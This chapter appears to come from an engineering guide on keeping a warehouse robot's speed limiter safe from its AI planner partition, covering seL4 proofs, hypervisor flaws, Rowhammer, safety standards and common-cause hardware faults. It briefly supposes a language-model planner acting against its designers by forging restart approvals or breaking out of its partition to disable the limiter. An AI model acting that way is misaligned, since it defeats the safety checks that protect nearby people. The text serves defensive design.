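| "Operator has approved a restart" | Require a button wired to the safety partition |

A wrong value for the current speed would be particularly dangerous. Braking distance grows with the square of the speed, so if the AI partition reported 0.5 metres per second while the robot was moving at 2, the limiter would underestimate the braking distance by a factor of 16.

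False messages about docking and restarting can be dangerous even though they contain no speed. A robot that docks has to drive closer to objects than its normal zones allow, so a false docking message would switch off part of the protection. The rover also stays stopped until an operator acknowledges the stop. If that acknowledgement travelled over Wi-Fi through the AI partition, faulty or hostile software there could forge it.

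The safety partition must therefore own the LiDAR, the wheel sensors, the clock, the restart button, the motor controller, the brakes and the only means of resetting the watchdog. If the limiter also needs camera images, the safety partition should own the camera and pass copies to the planner, as the rover did with its LiDAR data. The rover team kept camera images out of the safety partition because lighting affects them and they give less accurate distances.

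Even with these rules, the AI partition can always stop the robot by reporting people who aren't there or by sending nothing. In a warehouse, this only wastes working time, but a drone's safety partition must be able to land the drone using only the partition's own sensors.

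## When the AI partition is compromised

The fourth premise is that the AI partition cannot break the partitioning layer. A partition is compromised when an attacker, or software acting against its designers' intent, controls what it executes. A faulty planner makes mistakes more or less at random, but an attacker who controls Linux can search for a request that the hypervisor handles wrongly. Mathematical proofs for the seL4 kernel cover hostile partitions, and attackers failed to break out of an seL4 partition during a helicopter flight in 2017. However, the proofs don't yet cover multicore systems, and the helicopter's flight controls ran on a separate computer.

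### Faults and attackers

The example robot's AI partition has the network connection and most of the third-party code, so an attacker could get in several ways, such as through a bug in the Wi-Fi driver or a malicious update to a Python library. A planner that includes a language model able to write and run programs could also act against its designers' intent without any attacker, and the limiter needs the same protection in that case.

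Suppose the hypervisor offers Linux a service that takes a 64-bit number, and one possible value makes the hypervisor overwrite the limiter's memory. A faulty driver that sent a million random numbers a second would take about 585,000 years, on average, to hit that value. An attacker who has studied the hypervisor's code can send it on the first attempt. The defect therefore hardly matters for accidental faults, but it makes the hypervisor useless against an attacker.

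Attackers also change the earlier calculation of harm, *r* × (*d* + (1 − *d*) × *p*), where *d* is the share of unsafe episodes that disable the limiter. For accidental faults, *d* might be 1 in 100,000. An attacker who can break the hypervisor disables the limiter before commanding full speed, so *d* is 1 and the limiter gives no protection. A whole fleet could fail in one afternoon, because the same attack would work on every robot with the same software.

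A safety certificate doesn't rule out such defects, because assessors judge how rigorously the developers worked. Tests can run every line of the faulty service thousands of times without using the dangerous number. GCVE's *CVE-2026-4017* (2026), an entry in a public vulnerability database, describes a buffer overflow in the QNX kernel. It affected both the ordinary development platform and versions of QNX OS for Safety, the product with SIL 3 and ASIL D certificates. An attacker with local access could use it to read information, alter data or crash the kernel. GCVE's *CVE-2025-8090* (2026), published in January 2026, describes another kernel flaw that affected both products. An attacker inside a Linux virtual machine would probably have to take over the QNX process that hosts it before using either flaw.

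An attacker may not need to exploit a defect. The Linux system that starts Jailhouse can shut down other partitions with an ordinary command, and a Linux system that manages the flash chip can replace the limiter's program before the next boot. A faulty planner is unlikely to do either, but an attacker would try both early.

### What seL4's developers proved

seL4 is a microkernel, which means that only a minimum of code runs with full privileges. It has about 10,000 lines of C and can host Linux in a virtual machine. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe a chain of proofs about it. A proof assistant, Isabelle/HOL, checks the reasoning by computer, so nobody has to rely on the mathematicians' care.

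Programs on seL4 can use memory, devices and message channels only through capabilities. A capability is a reference to one object together with a set of rights to it. On the example robot, the AI partition would have capabilities to write the planner's proposals and read the LiDAR distances, but none for the limiter's memory or the motor controller.

The first and largest proof concerns functional correctness. The developers wrote a formal specification of what the kernel should do in response to every possible request, then proved that the C code never does anything else. In symbols,

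behaviours of the C code ⊆ behaviours that the specification permits.

Anything true of every behaviour the specification permits is therefore true of the code. If the specification requires the kernel to refuse any request that lacks the right capability, and to change nothing, the code does so for all 2⁶⁴ values of a 64-bit number, including any that tests would miss. Heiser (2026), in *seL4*, lists defects that the proof rules out, such as stack overflows, accesses outside an array and kernel crashes. The original proof took 11 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof script for 8,500 lines of C. For some processors, an automatic tool also proves that the compiled program matches the C code, so a compiler bug can't invalidate the result.

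A correct kernel could still be insecure if its specification were bad. For instance, the specification might let any program map any page of memory, and the kernel would then allow it. The developers therefore proved further properties of the specification, which also hold for the code.

Authority confinement means that no component ever gains more rights than the access policy allows. The policy lists the components and the rights each has over the others. Linux may create objects, delete them and pass capabilities in any order, but it will never gain the right to write to the limiter's memory unless the policy grants it.

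Rights aren't quite enough, because the kernel can write to all memory and does so while it handles requests. An attacker with only the permitted capabilities might still cause the kernel to change something else. The integrity proof rules this out by showing that whatever a component does, including any request it makes to the kernel, it can change only the data that the policy allows. In an example from Klein and colleagues, a component whose only right over another is to send it messages can alter the receiver's message buffer and the state of the receiving thread, but nothing else outside itself. The integrity proof is the most important of the security proofs for the speed limiter.

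The last property, noninterference, concerns the flow of information between partitions. Suppose two runs of the robot differ only in a secret key stored in the safety partition. If the policy allows no information to flow from that partition to Linux, the data available to Linux must be the same in both runs. seL4 has a version called intransitive noninterference, in which permissions don't chain together. For example, if the safety partition may send data to a logging program, which may send data to Linux, the key could reach Linux only through the logging program, which can remove it first. The example limiter has few secrets, so this proof is less useful for it than the integrity proof.

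The noninterference proof also has stricter conditions. Its original version required DMA to be off and did not allow the kernel to deliver interrupts from devices, according to slides from NICTA (2013), the Australian research centre where seL4 began. Under those restrictions, a limiter would have to keep checking the LiDAR for new data instead of waiting for an interrupt.

seL4 also deals with a problem that Blasum raised about kernels running out of storage. The kernel allocates no memory of its own after start-up. A program that wants another thread must supply the memory for it, so Linux can use up only its own share.

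seL4 enforces whatever access policy the builders wrote, including any mistakes in it. If an engineer accidentally gives Linux a page of the limiter's memory, seL4 will allow Linux to access it. A running system can contain tens of thousands of kernel objects and capabilities, too many to set up reliably by hand. A tool called CAmkES generates them from a diagram of components and connections, along with a proof that the result matches the diagram. A separate proof covers the program that creates these objects at start-up, but Klein and colleagues had completed it only for a precise model of that program, not for its code.

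### Assumptions behind the proofs

The seL4 Foundation's *What the Proofs Assume* sets out the conditions under which the proofs hold. They translate to the robot as follows:

| Assumption | Importance for the example robot |
|---|---|
| About 340 lines of assembly code on Arm are correct | This code enters and leaves the kernel and operates hardware directly |
| About 1,200 lines of start-up code are correct | An error could leave the kernel in a bad state before the limiter starts |
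| The kernel manages caches and stored address translations correctly | An outdated translation could direct Linux's writes to the wrong page |
| The hardware works as its formal model predicts | A flipped bit or a processor bug can invalidate any of the guarantees |
| Devices that use DMA are absent or well behaved | The camera, network controller and GPU all use DMA |
| For confidentiality, information doesn't leak through timing | An attacker might infer secrets from small delays |

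A short list of conditions is much easier to check than a whole kernel, and suppliers of unverified kernels rely on most of the same conditions without stating them as clearly. But the conditions can be false. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 16.0.0 Release* (July 2026) lists fixes for three security flaws, two of which affected verified configurations. One, in the code that manages caches on 32-bit Arm processors, let a program with enough capabilities crash the kernel. The other could let software in one virtual machine overwrite a processor register that another virtual machine was using. Both were in operations that the proofs assume to be correct. The third and most serious flaw let software escape a virtual machine on Intel-type processors, in a configuration without proofs.

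Version 17.0.0 of seL4 later fixed more problems outside the scope of the proofs. The seL4 Foundation thanks Anthropic in *seL4 News* for reporting several of them. None of these flaws contradicts the proofs, but they show that "verified" is a poor description of the whole product. A builder needs to track security fixes for seL4 as for any other kernel.

### Processors and configurations with proofs

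The proofs apply to particular processors and build settings. The table combines the seL4 Foundation's *Verified Configurations* with the foundation's news from later in 2026:

| Processor | Hypervisor mode | What the proofs cover |
|---|---|---|
| 32-bit Arm | No | Functional correctness, integrity, confidentiality and the compiled program |
| 32-bit Arm | Yes | Functional correctness |
| 64-bit Arm | Yes | Functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality |
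| 64-bit RISC-V | No | Functional correctness, integrity and confidentiality |
| 64-bit x86 (Intel and AMD) | No | Functional correctness |
| Several cores of any type | Either | No completed proof |

The 64-bit Arm row matters most for robots, because NVIDIA's Jetson boards and most similar chips use these processors. Proofcraft completed the confidentiality proof for this architecture in 2026. According to Barry (2026), who works there, the architecture's security proofs also cover the virtual processors that guest systems such as Linux use. A builder can therefore cite a proof that, on one core of such a chip, a compromised Linux guest cannot alter another partition's data, as long as the proof's assumptions hold.

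The example robot, however, needs several cores. The seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Version 13.0.0 Release* (2024) describes the combination of hypervisor mode and multiple cores as unverified and not thoroughly tested, and reports a fix for a bug in it that could crash the kernel. Developers are working on proofs for a multikernel, in which each core has its own copy of the kernel, and the seL4 Foundation's *Development Roadmap* schedules completion for the third quarter of 2028. Until then, a builder who runs the planner on eleven cores and the limiter on the twelfth is using a kernel whose code is mostly proven, but not for that configuration.

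None of the verified configurations covers the SMMU, so unverified code has to contain an attacker who controls the drivers for the camera, network controller or GPU. A builder has to test and review that code by conventional means.

The other gap is timing. seL4's optional scheduling system for mixing critical and less critical software can limit a network driver, for example, to 2 microseconds of processor time in every 10. Proofcraft proved the system's functional correctness on RISC-V in 2026 and is now adapting the proof to 64-bit Arm. Even when complete, the Arm proof will cover only processor time, so an attacker could still make the limiter late by flooding a memory bank with requests.

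### The Little Bird helicopter

The best-known test of seL4 against attackers came from High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), a programme of DARPA, the US military's research agency. Its main test vehicle was Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a full-sized helicopter that can fly itself. The helicopter had a mission computer, which communicated with the ground and managed the camera, and a flight computer, which read the sensors and flew the aircraft.

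In 2013, a red team of professional security testers attacked the unmodified helicopter. Cofer, Gacek and colleagues report in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software* that the team broke in within an hour, through configuration and memory problems in third-party components. According to DARPA's *HACMS*, the testers then easily reached the flight computer. They could have crashed the helicopter or sent it anywhere they chose.

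The engineers rebuilt the mission computer in stages, first putting all its old software, including Linux, into one virtual machine on seL4. Klein and colleagues stress that this step adds no security by itself, because an attacker who breaks into the virtual machine still controls everything that matters. Security improved when the engineers split the software into separate partitions with limited connections between them. They rewrote critical parts, such as authentication, in a language that prevents memory errors, and left the camera software in its own Linux virtual machine.

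The red team then had six weeks to attack the new system and failed. The programme next gave the testers root access (full administrator rights) in the camera's virtual machine. They also had the source code and all documentation, but they could not get out of that virtual machine, on the ground or in flight. In February 2017, the helicopter flew its planned route in Arizona while rogue camera software and a virus from a USB device attacked the mission computer. The safety pilot on board didn't need to touch the controls.

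This is strong evidence about one kind of isolation, because the attackers started with more access than most real attackers would have, and the red team's final report found no isolation failures in the verified components. The report described the vehicles as resilient against "most forms of attack", a more cautious claim than DARPA's account of a mathematical guarantee.

But the flight computer was a separate machine with its own processor and memory. It ran VxWorks, a commercial real-time operating system without comparable proofs. Cofer and colleagues considered this acceptable because the mission computer stood between the flight computer and the outside world. The hostile camera software shared a processor with the programs that authenticated and forwarded commands, but not with those that kept the helicopter in the air. Even if it had severely slowed the whole mission computer, the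 flight computer could have kept flying the helicopter.

The test therefore did not show that a flight controller is safe on the same processor as hostile software. To copy the tested arrangement, the builders of the example robot would run seL4 on the main chip and put the speed limiter on a second computer that controls the motors. If they keep the limiter on the same chip as Linux, the helicopter test supports their claim that Linux cannot write to the limiter's memory, but not their claim that Linux cannot delay the limiter.

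The programme also excluded some attacks from the start. Its engineers assumed that an authorised operator may issue any command, even one that destroys the aircraft, so the test did not cover harmful but valid messages. They excluded radio jamming because they accepted that nobody can prevent it.

### Flaws in other hypervisors and kernels

Most hypervisors have no such proofs, and many are much larger. *TenonOS* (2025), a paper on an operating system for embedded devices, puts traditional type-1 hypervisors at up to hundreds of thousands of lines of code and describes them as practically impossible to audit in full. Heiser cites a rule of thumb of one to three bugs per 1,000 lines. At that rate, a hypervisor of 300,000 lines would contain 300 to 900 bugs, and one the size of Jailhouse (7,400 lines) would contain roughly 7 to 22. Attackers can exploit only a fraction of these bugs, but they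 need only one that they can reach from Linux.

Public vulnerability reports describe flaws at this boundary. Qualcomm's *March 2025 Security Bulletin* (2025) describes possible memory corruption during communication between the primary and guest virtual machines on its QNX-based platform for cars. GCVE's *CVE-2025-47353* (2025) describes memory corruption when the same platform processes a request from a guest. Both flaws concern code that the chip maker wrote around the kernel, which a certificate for the kernel alone would not cover. Heiser also mentions critical vulnerabilities in QNX, INTEGRITY and Lynx, three commercial systems for safety-critical machines. He helped create seL4, so he has an interest in the comparison, though the QNX entries support him.

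Hypervisors that depend on Linux inherit its flaws. *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (The Hacker News, October 2026) reported a flaw that let a virtual machine read the host's memory in a cloud company's live systems. The flaw allowed control of the host only in laboratory tests. Reading memory would not stop the example robot's limiter, but taking control of the host would.

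Counting published flaws is a poor way to choose a product. Researchers study Linux and QNX closely, so they find and report more flaws there than in an obscure kernel whose source code few outsiders have seen. Such a kernel may have no published flaws only because nobody has looked. A published flaw also doesn't mean that attackers have used it, and the database entries for the July QNX flaw and the later Qualcomm flaw record no exploitation. Published flaws are more useful as evidence that the fourth premise can fail in products that careful engineers built for safety.

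Kovacs (2026), in *AI Agents Got Root on Linux via 948 Kernel Flaws*, reports that an unreleased OpenAI model found and exploited 948 distinct Linux kernel flaws in one scan for about $1.2 million. A builder can therefore no longer expect a defect that people have overlooked for years to stay unfound.

Flaws below the hypervisor can be just as serious, because firmware runs first and can alter the hypervisor. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) describes such a flaw in EDK II, the open-source project behind most server firmware. The company helped patch it but warns that the fix could take months to reach machines in use. It may take even longer to reach robots in the field, because installing new firmware usually means taking them out of service.

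### Leaks and memory faults in the hardware

Some attacks work even if the hypervisor has no bugs. Since 2018, researchers have disclosed a series of processor flaws, beginning with Spectre and Meltdown, that let software infer data it has no permission to read. The flaws arise because processors do some work in advance to save time, and that work leaves traces in caches and other shared parts. The address tables still block direct access, but a program can sometimes deduce another partition's data by timing its own operations.

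These leaks don't change the limiter's memory, but they matter if the safety partition stores a secret, such as the key that authenticates software updates or an operator's restart command. An attacker who learned that key could forge a command that the limiter would accept. The simplest protection is to keep such keys out of the main chip's shared memory, for instance in a separate security chip.

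Rowhammer is more dangerous for the limiter because it changes data. Memory chips store bits as tiny electrical charges in closely packed rows, and very frequent access to some rows can flip bits in neighboring rows. If those neighboring rows belong to the limiter, Linux can change the limiter's data without making a forbidden write, so the address tables and firewalls don't detect it. Radiation can also flip bits, but it does so at random, while an attacker can keep trying until something useful changes. Heiser says that seL4's guarantees can't be relied on in this case.

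Error-correcting memory makes Rowhammer attacks harder. Newer memory chips have further protections, but researchers have repeatedly found ways around earlier ones. Rowhammer affects main memory, so a safety island's own on-chip memory is a good place for a limiter that has to withstand attackers, if it fits there. On-chip memory also protects the limiter against floods of memory traffic.

### Security standards

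Security standards ask about attackers directly, but most of them assess something narrower than the whole robot.

BSI issued its certificates for PikeOS under the Common Criteria, a scheme in which evaluators search a product for weaknesses and try to exploit them. They grade the attacks it must resist by the time, expertise, inside knowledge and equipment required. No other certificate comes as close to testing the fourth premise. It still falls short of seL4's proofs, because even the highest level, 7, requires formal reasoning about the design but no proof of the code. Klein and colleagues note that their proof about seL4's start-up program, the weakest in their chain, already exceeds what level 7 would require. But an evaluation can examine things that a proof assumes, such as delivery, manuals and start-up.

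ISO/SAE 21434, the standard for vehicle cybersecurity, mainly covers a company's processes. Engineers must identify what an attacker could damage, work out possible attack paths, rate how feasible each one is and decide how to treat the risk. They must also monitor for new vulnerabilities after the vehicle goes on sale. The standard doesn't specify how strong isolation must be. Such an analysis would be useful for the example robot because engineers would have to trace the path from the Wi-Fi driver through the hypervisor to the motors and judge each step.

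IEC 62443, for industrial control systems, divides a plant into zones with similar security needs and conduits that carry data between them. The AI partition and the safety partition can be treated as two zones, with the shared buffers as the conduit. The standard's security levels describe the kind of attack to be resisted. Level 1 covers casual or accidental violations, level 2 simple deliberate attacks, level 3 skilled attackers with moderate resources, and level 4 skilled attackers with extensive resources. These levels are unrelated to SILs, so a limiter could meet SIL 3 and still fail against a level 2 attack.

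From 20 January 2027, the European Union's Machinery Regulation, (EU) 2023/1230, will make protection against attackers a general legal requirement for machinery. It replaces a directive from 2006. Manufacturers must identify the software and data that are critical to safety and protect them adequately against accidental or intentional corruption. The machine must be able to show which safety-relevant software it contains and must collect evidence of any intervention in that software. Control systems must also withstand reasonably foreseeable malicious attempts that could lead to a hazardous situation, where the circumstances and risks make this appropriate.

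The regulation doesn't prescribe a technology or require separate computers. The builders of the example robot could still use a hypervisor, but its resistance to accidental faults would no longer be enough to justify it. They would also need to record changes to the limiter's program, and storing that record where Linux can erase it would make little sense. A certificate under an EU cybersecurity scheme, including the one based on the Common Criteria, can serve as evidence of compliance with the requirements it covers. The terms "adequately" and "reasonably foreseeable" are open to interpretation, and their meaning will change as attacks become easier to carry out.

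### Joint or separate evidence

Companies usually have separate safety and security teams, and engineers disagree about whether they should produce a single argument. Supporters of a joint argument point out that the robot injures a person just as badly whether a bug or an attacker disabled the limiter. Both teams also rely on the same address tables, firewalls and configuration, and separate teams can each assume that the other has checked them.

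Safety and security teams can also make incompatible decisions. A firewall that refuses requests silently suits the security team but can leave the limiter with incorrect information. If a drone detects an intrusion in flight, shutting down may be the secure response, but the drone would fall.

The main reason to keep the safety and security arguments separate is that their evidence goes out of date at different rates. A safety argument can remain valid for years if the machine and its use stay the same, but a newly published attack can invalidate a security argument overnight, even if nobody has changed the robot. Safety engineers also multiply failure rates, as in the earlier calculations, and nobody can give a credible rate for attacks by a determined person. A merged argument could therefore mix solid numbers with guesses and need reassessment every month.

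The existing standards treat safety and cybersecurity as separate but connected disciplines. The 2010 edition of IEC 61508 calls for an analysis of security threats if malicious action is reasonably foreseeable, and refers engineers to other documents for guidance. ISO 26262 requires communication between the safety and cybersecurity teams. Neither standard explains how to combine the results of safety and security work. A formal proof of integrity could serve both purposes because it covers both bugs and attacks. However, a panel description in the seL4 Foundation's *seL4 Summit 2026 Abstracts* (2026) complains that certification schemes still resist making formal verification mandatory.

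This arrangement is hardest to maintain when the hypervisor needs a patch. When someone publishes a flaw in a certified hypervisor, the builders can either keep a version that attackers know how to break or install a fix that the certificate doesn't yet cover. The fix may also take a long time to arrive. Of the 5,087 vulnerabilities that Anthropic (2026) had disclosed to open-source projects by 2 November 2026, the company knew of patches for only 629.

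Separate safety and security arguments with explicit links are probably the better choice for the example robot. Wherever the safety argument relies on isolation, it should cite the security evidence, the exact software version and a date for the next review. If a new hypervisor flaw were published, the builders would then have to reassess those parts of the safety argument. Until they had done so, they could disconnect the robots from the network or limit their top speed with a device outside the main chip.

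## Shared hardware and common-cause failure

The fifth premise about the example robot is that no fault in the hardware shared by the speed limiter and the planner makes both fail. A hypervisor can't guarantee this, because it depends on the same power, clock and memory as the partitions it separates. Circuits that detect hardware faults reduce the risk, and so does a safety island with its own power and clock. NVIDIA rates the island on IGX Thor one level higher than the rest of the chip.

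### Failure of the processor itself

Partitioning, as Rushby conceived it, doesn't protect a function from the failure of its own processor. That requires copies of the function on several processors. Partitioning may confine a brief hardware fault to the partition it hits, but Rushby treats this as a side benefit.

Rushby argues that isolating two functions is still useful even if both stop when their processor fails, because a function that does the wrong thing is often more dangerous than one that stops. The robot's builders can accept a fault that stops the planner and the limiter together, as long as the motors stop too, but not a fault that leaves both running on the same wrong data.

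On a single chip, the two partitions share at least the following:

| Shared part | Example of a fault that affects both partitions |
|---|---|
| Power supply | The voltage sags, and cores miscalculate or stop |
| Clock | The clock runs fast, and both partitions measure time wrongly |
| Reset | A false reset signal restarts every core |
| Temperature | The cooling fails, and the chip slows down or switches off |
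| Main memory | The memory controller stops answering |
| Interconnect | One stuck request blocks the traffic behind it |
| Boot code | Damaged boot code prevents both partitions from starting |
| Hypervisor | An error in its code or tables stops every partition |

Suppose the clock behind the chip's timers runs 25% fast. The limiter counts pulses from its wheel sensor for what the timer shows as 10 milliseconds, but only 8 have passed, so it calculates a speed of 2.4 metres per second when the robot is moving at 3. With the braking figures used earlier, it then allows 1.44 metres for a stop that needs 2.1. The planner uses the same clock, so it also brakes too late, and the limiter doesn't intervene in time to correct it. The robot hits the wall at about 2 metres per second.

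EEPower's *On-Chip Redundancy and the Myth of Independence*, an article about battery electronics, describes the same problem. Measurements that depend on one clock or voltage reference can all be wrong in the same way, so comparing them does not reveal the error.

If the cooling fan fails, the chip slows its cores to limit heat, most of which comes from the GPU running the planner. The limiter normally needs 4 milliseconds of its 10-millisecond cycle, so it starts to miss deadlines when its core falls below 40% of normal speed. If the temperature keeps rising, the chip switches off and stops both partitions, even though the hypervisor's address tables and schedule have been correct throughout.

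A memory fault can stop both partitions without warning. If two bits flip in one word of the hypervisor's code, typical error-correcting memory detects the error but can't correct it. The next core that fetches that word from memory receives an error, and the hypervisor may have no safe way to continue. If it halts the chip, only the motor controller's own timeout stops the robot.

### Dependent-failure analysis

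Engineers look for such faults with a dependent-failure analysis. Jang, Kim and colleagues describe three steps in *ISO 26262 Dependent Failure Analysis using PSS*. Engineers first identify possible root causes, called initiators. For each initiator, they look for coupling factors, the shared features or relationships through which it can affect several elements. They then confirm that their safety measures prevent the failure or limit the damage.

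In the fan example, the broken fan is the initiator and the shared chip is the coupling factor. The builders could fit a second fan, which makes the initiator less likely, or move the limiter to a chip with its own cooling, which removes the coupling. A high-temperature alarm would not prevent the initiator or remove the coupling, but it could stop the robot while the limiter still works.

Jang and colleagues at Samsung and the design-tool maker Cadence automated part of this analysis for a simulated chip. Several cores repeatedly updated values in the same 64-byte line of memory. Of their actions, 85% were ordinary work, and in the other 15% the test injected an error into a core, an address table or the memory. Meanwhile, the test changed clock speeds, switched cores on and off, and locked regions of memory. The team recorded how long the chip took to recover in hundreds of these scenarios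 and which disturbance delayed recovery most.

They also describe how an error in a memory region that one core has locked can leave other cores waiting forever. A simulation can find many such combinations, but only among the faults that engineers have modelled, and a model of the chip doesn't include the robot's fan or battery.

People and tools can also be shared causes of failure. Eclipse S-CORE's *DFA failure initiators*, a checklist for vehicle software, includes shared configuration data and operating systems. For elements that must be developed independently, it adds the same programming tools, the same staff and the same social and cultural background. If one engineer misreads the LiDAR manual and writes drivers for both the planner and the limiter, both drivers may contain the same mistake, even if they run on separate chips.

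### The beta factor

Engineers quantify shared causes of failure with the beta factor, β, the fraction of a channel's failures that also affect the other channel. A channel here is a set of hardware and software that can perform the safety function by itself. Two speed limiters that can each stop the robot would be two channels. The planner isn't a channel because it doesn't enforce the speed limit.

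exida's *The Importance of Considering Common Cause with Redundant Systems* gives the formula: if a channel fails at rate λ, both fail together at rate β × λ. Engineers often count chip failures in FIT (failures in time), the number per billion hours.

Suppose each limiter fails at 1,000 FIT, or 10⁻⁶ per hour. The motors keep running at their last speed when no limiter responds, so a limiter that stops is as dangerous as one that miscalculates. Either limiter alone can still stop the robot. Technicians test both every 10,000 hours and repair any fault, but no fault comes to light earlier. If *T* is the time between tests, both limiters fail at an average rate of about

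((1 − β) × λ)² × *T* + β × λ.

The first term covers separate failures that happen to overlap, and the second covers shared causes.

| β | Overlapping separate failures, per hour | Shared causes, per hour | Total, per hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 0 | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 1% | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.0 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 5% | 0.9 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 5.9 × 10⁻⁸ |
| 25% | 0.6 × 10⁻⁸ | 25.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.6 × 10⁻⁷ |

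At a β of 1%, shared causes double the total failure rate. At 25%, the total exceeds 10⁻⁷ per hour, the most that SIL 3 permits.

These percentages come from IEC 61508. Its tables for redundant equipment in general give 0.5% to 5% for programmable electronics, according to exida. For two channels on one chip, Annex E of Part 2 accepts a β of up to 25%. Meany, a safety engineer at the chip maker Analog Devices, calls this high by comparison in *Functional Safety for Integrated Circuits* and adds that the annex seems to be written for small microcontrollers with duplicated cores. The annex gives no guidance on channels of different designs or on the independence of a circuit from its on-chip monitor. A large AI chip is even further from what the annex covers.

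Kanekawa (2013), in *Potential of Fault-Detection Coverage by means of On-Chip Redundancy*, argues against a fixed 25% limit on β. At 400 FIT, a β of 25% gives 100 FIT of shared failures, or 10⁻⁷ per hour, which is the SIL 3 limit. A more reliable chip could therefore have a higher β and still meet SIL 3, such as 50% at 200 FIT. Kanekawa concludes that one chip could reach SIL 4 if it detected enough of the shared failures, whereas Meany doubts that a single chip can exceed SIL 3. The arithmetic supports Kanekawa, but it depends on β, which engineers usually estimate from design checklists and can rarely measure.

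### What the diagnostics detect

Chips for safety functions contain circuits that look for hardware faults while the machine runs. Bit flips from radiation are temporary and disappear when software writes a new value, according to Infineon, but *Trikarenos* (2024) notes that even neutrons in the atmosphere can crash car electronics. Each circuit detects only certain faults:

| Mechanism | What it detects | What it can miss |
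|---|---|---|
| Error-correcting memory | One or two flipped bits in a stored word | A correct word that the controller wrote to the wrong address |
| Lockstep cores | A calculation error in one core | A software bug, a wrong input or the same error in both cores |
| Self-tests | Permanent damage, including damage to the monitors themselves | A brief error between tests |
| Voltage monitor | Voltage above or below set limits | Drift or oscillation within the limits |
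| Clock monitor | A difference between two clocks | An error that affects both clocks equally |
| External watchdog | A limiter that stops, or responds at the wrong time | A wrong calculation that finishes on time |

In lockstep, two cores run the same program and a circuit compares their results. It is still the dominant mechanism for ASIL D, according to *RISC-V Functional Safety for Autonomous Automotive Systems* (2026). But two identical cores in the same electrical state can make the same error at the same instant (*SafeLS*, 2023), and the circuit then detects no difference. One remedy is to run the second core one or two clock cycles behind the first. A voltage dip would then hit the cores at different points in the program, so their errors would probably differ.

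*Dynamic Lockstep Processors for Applications with Functional Safety Relevance* (2021) also describes a looser form of lockstep, in which each processor has its own clock and memory and the system compares only their results. This allows different software on each processor, but it needs twice the memory and may detect errors later. Comparing two cores can reveal an error but not which core is right, so the limiter usually has to stop the robot. The *Trikarenos* research chip has three cores, so two can outvote a faulty one, which would suit a drone because it has to keep flying.

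A voltage monitor with upper and lower limits detects the obvious failures of a voltage regulator, but it misses a slow drift or a rapid oscillation between those limits. If the voltage serves as the reference for a sensor, a small drift can make every reading wrong. In a guide to chips that it has since withdrawn, ISO (2016) lists the ways a regulator can fail and suggests having a separate circuit measure the voltage at intervals.

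An external watchdog has its own clock, and ideally its own power supply, so it can act when the whole chip has stopped. It works better with a window, so that it rejects resets that come too early as well as too late. If the chip's clock runs 25% fast, for example, the limiter resets the watchdog every 8 milliseconds instead of every 10. A watchdog with only a 20-millisecond timeout would accept this, but one that expects each reset between 9 and 20 milliseconds after the last would cut motor power at the first early reset.

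Power Systems Design's *Safe by Design* describes chips that combine such a watchdog with a supply monitor. IEC 61508 doesn't require these two functions to be on a separate chip, but Meany reports that some assessors insist on it because the watchdog and supply monitor are diagnostics of last resort.

### IGX Thor's ratings

For systematic faults, NVIDIA says in its June 2026 safety brief that its development process for the chip meets ISO 26262 up to ASIL D and is compatible with SIL 3. For random hardware faults, it rates the main chip at ASIL B, compatible with SIL 2, and the safety island at SIL 3.

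Texas Instruments uses the same pattern. Its *Safety Architectural Overview* (2022) rates the island at ASIL D and SIL 3 for random faults, and the rest of the chip at up to ASIL B and SIL 2. Both ratings depend on builders using the recommended diagnostics. The difference makes sense because running every core of a large AI chip in lockstep would halve its computing power, while duplicating a few small cores gives up much less.

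The ratings for IGX Thor are NVIDIA's own. In June 2026, TÜV Rheinland was still inspecting the computer's readiness for certification, according to GamesBeat's *Nvidia unveils Halos for Robotics to improve robot AI compute and safety*. That work builds on TÜV SÜD's earlier inspection of the chip.

The main chip has error-correcting memory, self-tests, and monitors for temperature, clocks and voltage. The island has its own power rail, clocks and memory, so the fast clock in the earlier example shouldn't affect a limiter running there.

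NVIDIA's *Functional Safety Island (FSI)* gives more detail about the island on Orin, the previous generation. The island has four pairs of lockstep cores, its own clock crystal, and firewalls against the rest of the chip. But it has no permanent storage, so the main chip's boot code loads its program at every start. If a fault damages the boot code, the island may never start. The island is also on the same silicon as the GPU and can overheat with it.

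A separate safety microcontroller on the circuit board covers some of these cases. On the Orin version of IGX, it is always on, monitors temperatures and voltages, and controls the main chip's power pins, according to NVIDIA's *Safety MCU*. NVIDIA lists some IGX Thor configurations with only the island and others with both the island and this microcontroller, so builders have to check which configuration they are buying.

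### Where NVIDIA puts the safety decision

In NVIDIA's warehouse blueprint, the camera-based application for forklifts, a small program called the Safety Decision Maker makes the final decisions. It can stop or slow machines, and it can temporarily switch off a forklift's own protective system when the area is clear. According to NVIDIA's launch article, this program runs on the safety island, separate from the AI software.

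This suggests that NVIDIA doesn't rely on partitioning alone where it wants the highest hardware rating. A hypervisor separates software, but it can't make the cores it runs on more reliable. Halos Core's QNX virtual machine runs on the main cores, so a limiter that depended only on that virtual machine would have SIL 2 hardware, whatever level QNX is certified to.

Builders can still reach SIL 3 with two channels. Meany explains that two circuits can together form a SIL 3 system if each has SIL 2 hardware and is developed to SIL 3. NVIDIA suggests pairing the main cores with the island's cores, but builders would have to show that few faults can affect both sets of cores.

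The ratings concern random hardware faults, and a hypervisor could isolate software perfectly on SIL 2 hardware, so the blueprint doesn't prove that NVIDIA considers its hypervisor unsafe. NVIDIA also offers the QNX virtual machine for safety functions, and its *Safety Core Guide* allows builders to run the Safety Decision Maker on the main processor instead of the safety island. Ordinary servers have no safety island, so the main processor is the only choice there.

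Part of the safety function still depends on the main chip after the Safety Decision Maker moves to the island. According to the guide, the software that collects camera events stays on the main processor, and a program there with full administrator rights relays the island's decisions to the forklift. If Linux crashes just after the island has switched off the forklift's protective system, the command to switch it back on may never arrive.

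The messages include a sequence number, a timestamp and a checksum, and the forklift's receiver acknowledges them. The receiver has a limit on missed heartbeats, the regular signals that show the link is working. The default is 10, but the guide's sample commands set it to 100. Builders should choose a much lower limit if the forklift can hurt someone before the limit is reached, and make sure its protective system switches back on when the link fails. The messages have no signature, so an attacker who controlled Linux could forge a command to switch off that protection.

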